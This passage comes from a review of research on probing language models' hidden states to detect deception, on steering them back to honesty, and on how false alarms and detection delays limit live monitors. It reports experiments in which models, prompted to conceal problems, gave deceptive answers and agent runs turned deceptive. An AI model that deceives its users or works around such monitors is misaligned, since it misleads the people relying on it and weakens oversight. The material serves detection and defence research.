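The same study also tests whether a model recognises its deception while producing it. It trained probes on hidden states from Qwen and gpt-oss as the models judged whether finished responses were deceptive, and these probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The probes trained on answers alone scored only 0.66 to 0.69 when applied to hidden states from the original generation. Random directions often did as well, partly because response length strongly affected the averages. The models may therefore recognise deception only when asked to look for it, or the averages may have obscured a signal present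 during generation.

### Steering after an alarm

Early detection is most useful if the system can still change the answer. In the agent study, the researchers steered only the runs that their detector flagged before the decisive step. It flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive runs and 48 of the 250 honest ones. Steering turned 121 of the flagged deceptive runs honest, but 13 of the flagged honest runs became deceptive. Overall, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%.

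Glover steered every answer without waiting for a detector to flag a lie. The prompts told the models to hide the problem, and without steering they answered honestly at most 7% of the time. Adding the honest direction raised this to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. Asking for honesty in the prompt instead gave only 1% to 11%. Nyoma, by contrast, could read a direction but could not use it to restore the truth.

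Glover could detect deception in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but steering restored honesty in only 3 to 9. In the smallest model, steering too strongly produced repetitive text about needing to cover something up. Glover suggests steering only once the probe detects deception. The reported detection accuracy comes from complete answers, so it isn't known whether the probe would detect deception early enough for this to work.

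### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the risk for a whole response is:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per token)^(number of tokens)

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per token would interrupt 87% of honest 200-token answers (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87). To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per token, or one in 20,000.

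Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, if every group of ten tokens always got the same result, a 200-token honest answer would get only 20 independent checks, and the risk of at least one false alarm would be 18%. If all 200 tokens always got the same result, the risk would be 1%. The per-token rate alone therefore can't be used to work out how many honest answers a monitor would interrupt.

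Even a low rate per answer can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 80% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers. In a million answers, the results would be:

| | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 |

About 7% of the alarms (800 of 10,790) would be correct. Catching every lie would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of honest answers would raise it to 44%, so the false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate.

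The agent detector looks much less useful when deception is rare. In the test, half of all runs were deceptive, and 82% of the runs it flagged for steering were deceptive. If only one run in 1,000 were deceptive, about one in 220 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A detector can still be useful for choosing which answers to check more carefully, even if only 7% of the answers it flags are lies. It would flag about 1% of all answers, and lies would be 74 times as common among those as among answers in general. A slower, more accurate judge could then review the flagged answers.

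### Alarm rules for live monitoring

Sequential tests reduce false alarms by requiring evidence to build up over several tokens. Wald's test assumes that the evidence follows one of two hypotheses from the start, but a response may be honest for many sentences before it becomes false. A related rule called CUSUM looks for a change partway through:

total = max(0, previous total + log [P(reading | false text) / P(reading | honest text)])

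The total never falls below zero, so a long honest passage can't cancel out later evidence of a falsehood. In this example, the alarm threshold is 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A rule that fired on any single reading of 2 or more would fire at token 2, just before the evidence reverses, while CUSUM fires at token 7. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays correct ones.

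Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this approach to passages that people had labelled as hallucinated. The detectors read 33 measurements per token, including token probabilities. In theory, the shortest possible average delay is approximately:

minimum delay = log(average number of honest tokens between false alarms) / average evidence per false token

Itkin estimated the average evidence at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens if one false alarm is allowed per 100 honest tokens. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so this rate would mean roughly one false alarm per honest response. Lowering the rate to one per 12,000 tokens, or about 1% of honest responses, would raise the minimum delay to only 2.7 tokens.

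Real detectors were much slower. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best ones took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the hallucinations they caught, and every detector missed more than two thirds of all hallucinations. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so the alarm often came after the first passage had ended. A simple linear detector took 31 tokens and a more flexible one without memory took 18, so most of the best detectors' improvement over the linear one came from scoring individual tokens better.

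Correlation between token scores makes the threshold hard to calculate. CUSUM treats every score as new evidence, so if one unusual name raises the scores of the next ten tokens, it counts much the same evidence ten times. Itkin found that the standard correction for this overshot about tenfold, because the correction relies on long-run averages and the detectors fired too early for those to apply.

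Like pooling, smoothing a probe's scores over recent tokens adds to this correlation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls a probe stateful if it uses earlier tokens in this way and stateless if it reads only the current token's hidden state.

De Negri and colleagues run the monitor on complete healthy responses and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of them ever trigger an alarm. The measured false-alarm rate already includes the effect of any correlation in those responses, so they don't need to calculate it separately. They fix the threshold before testing, so it works as intended only if later responses resemble the ones used to set it.

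De Negri and colleagues set their probes to allow alarms on 5% of healthy responses. In two of three models, the probes usually fired before the loop began, with the median first alarm coming 137 to 232 tokens ahead. In the third, they mostly fired after the loop had started. Because an alarm can come before a late failure by luck, the researchers also compared the probes with random alarms set to the same false-alarm rate. A study of lies would need this comparison too.

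To warn of a lie before it is written, a monitor would have to detect the model's commitment to it, with a delay shorter than the lead between that commitment and the first false word. In the stricter rerun by Zhang and colleagues, mean leads were only 3.5 to 13.7 tokens, so a delay like those Itkin measured would use up most or all of the lead. Long reasoning leaves a monitor more time. Merrill and Srivastava could recognise a commitment juncture only after the model had written the sentence, but on average more than a dozen sentences of reasoning still followed before the model acted.
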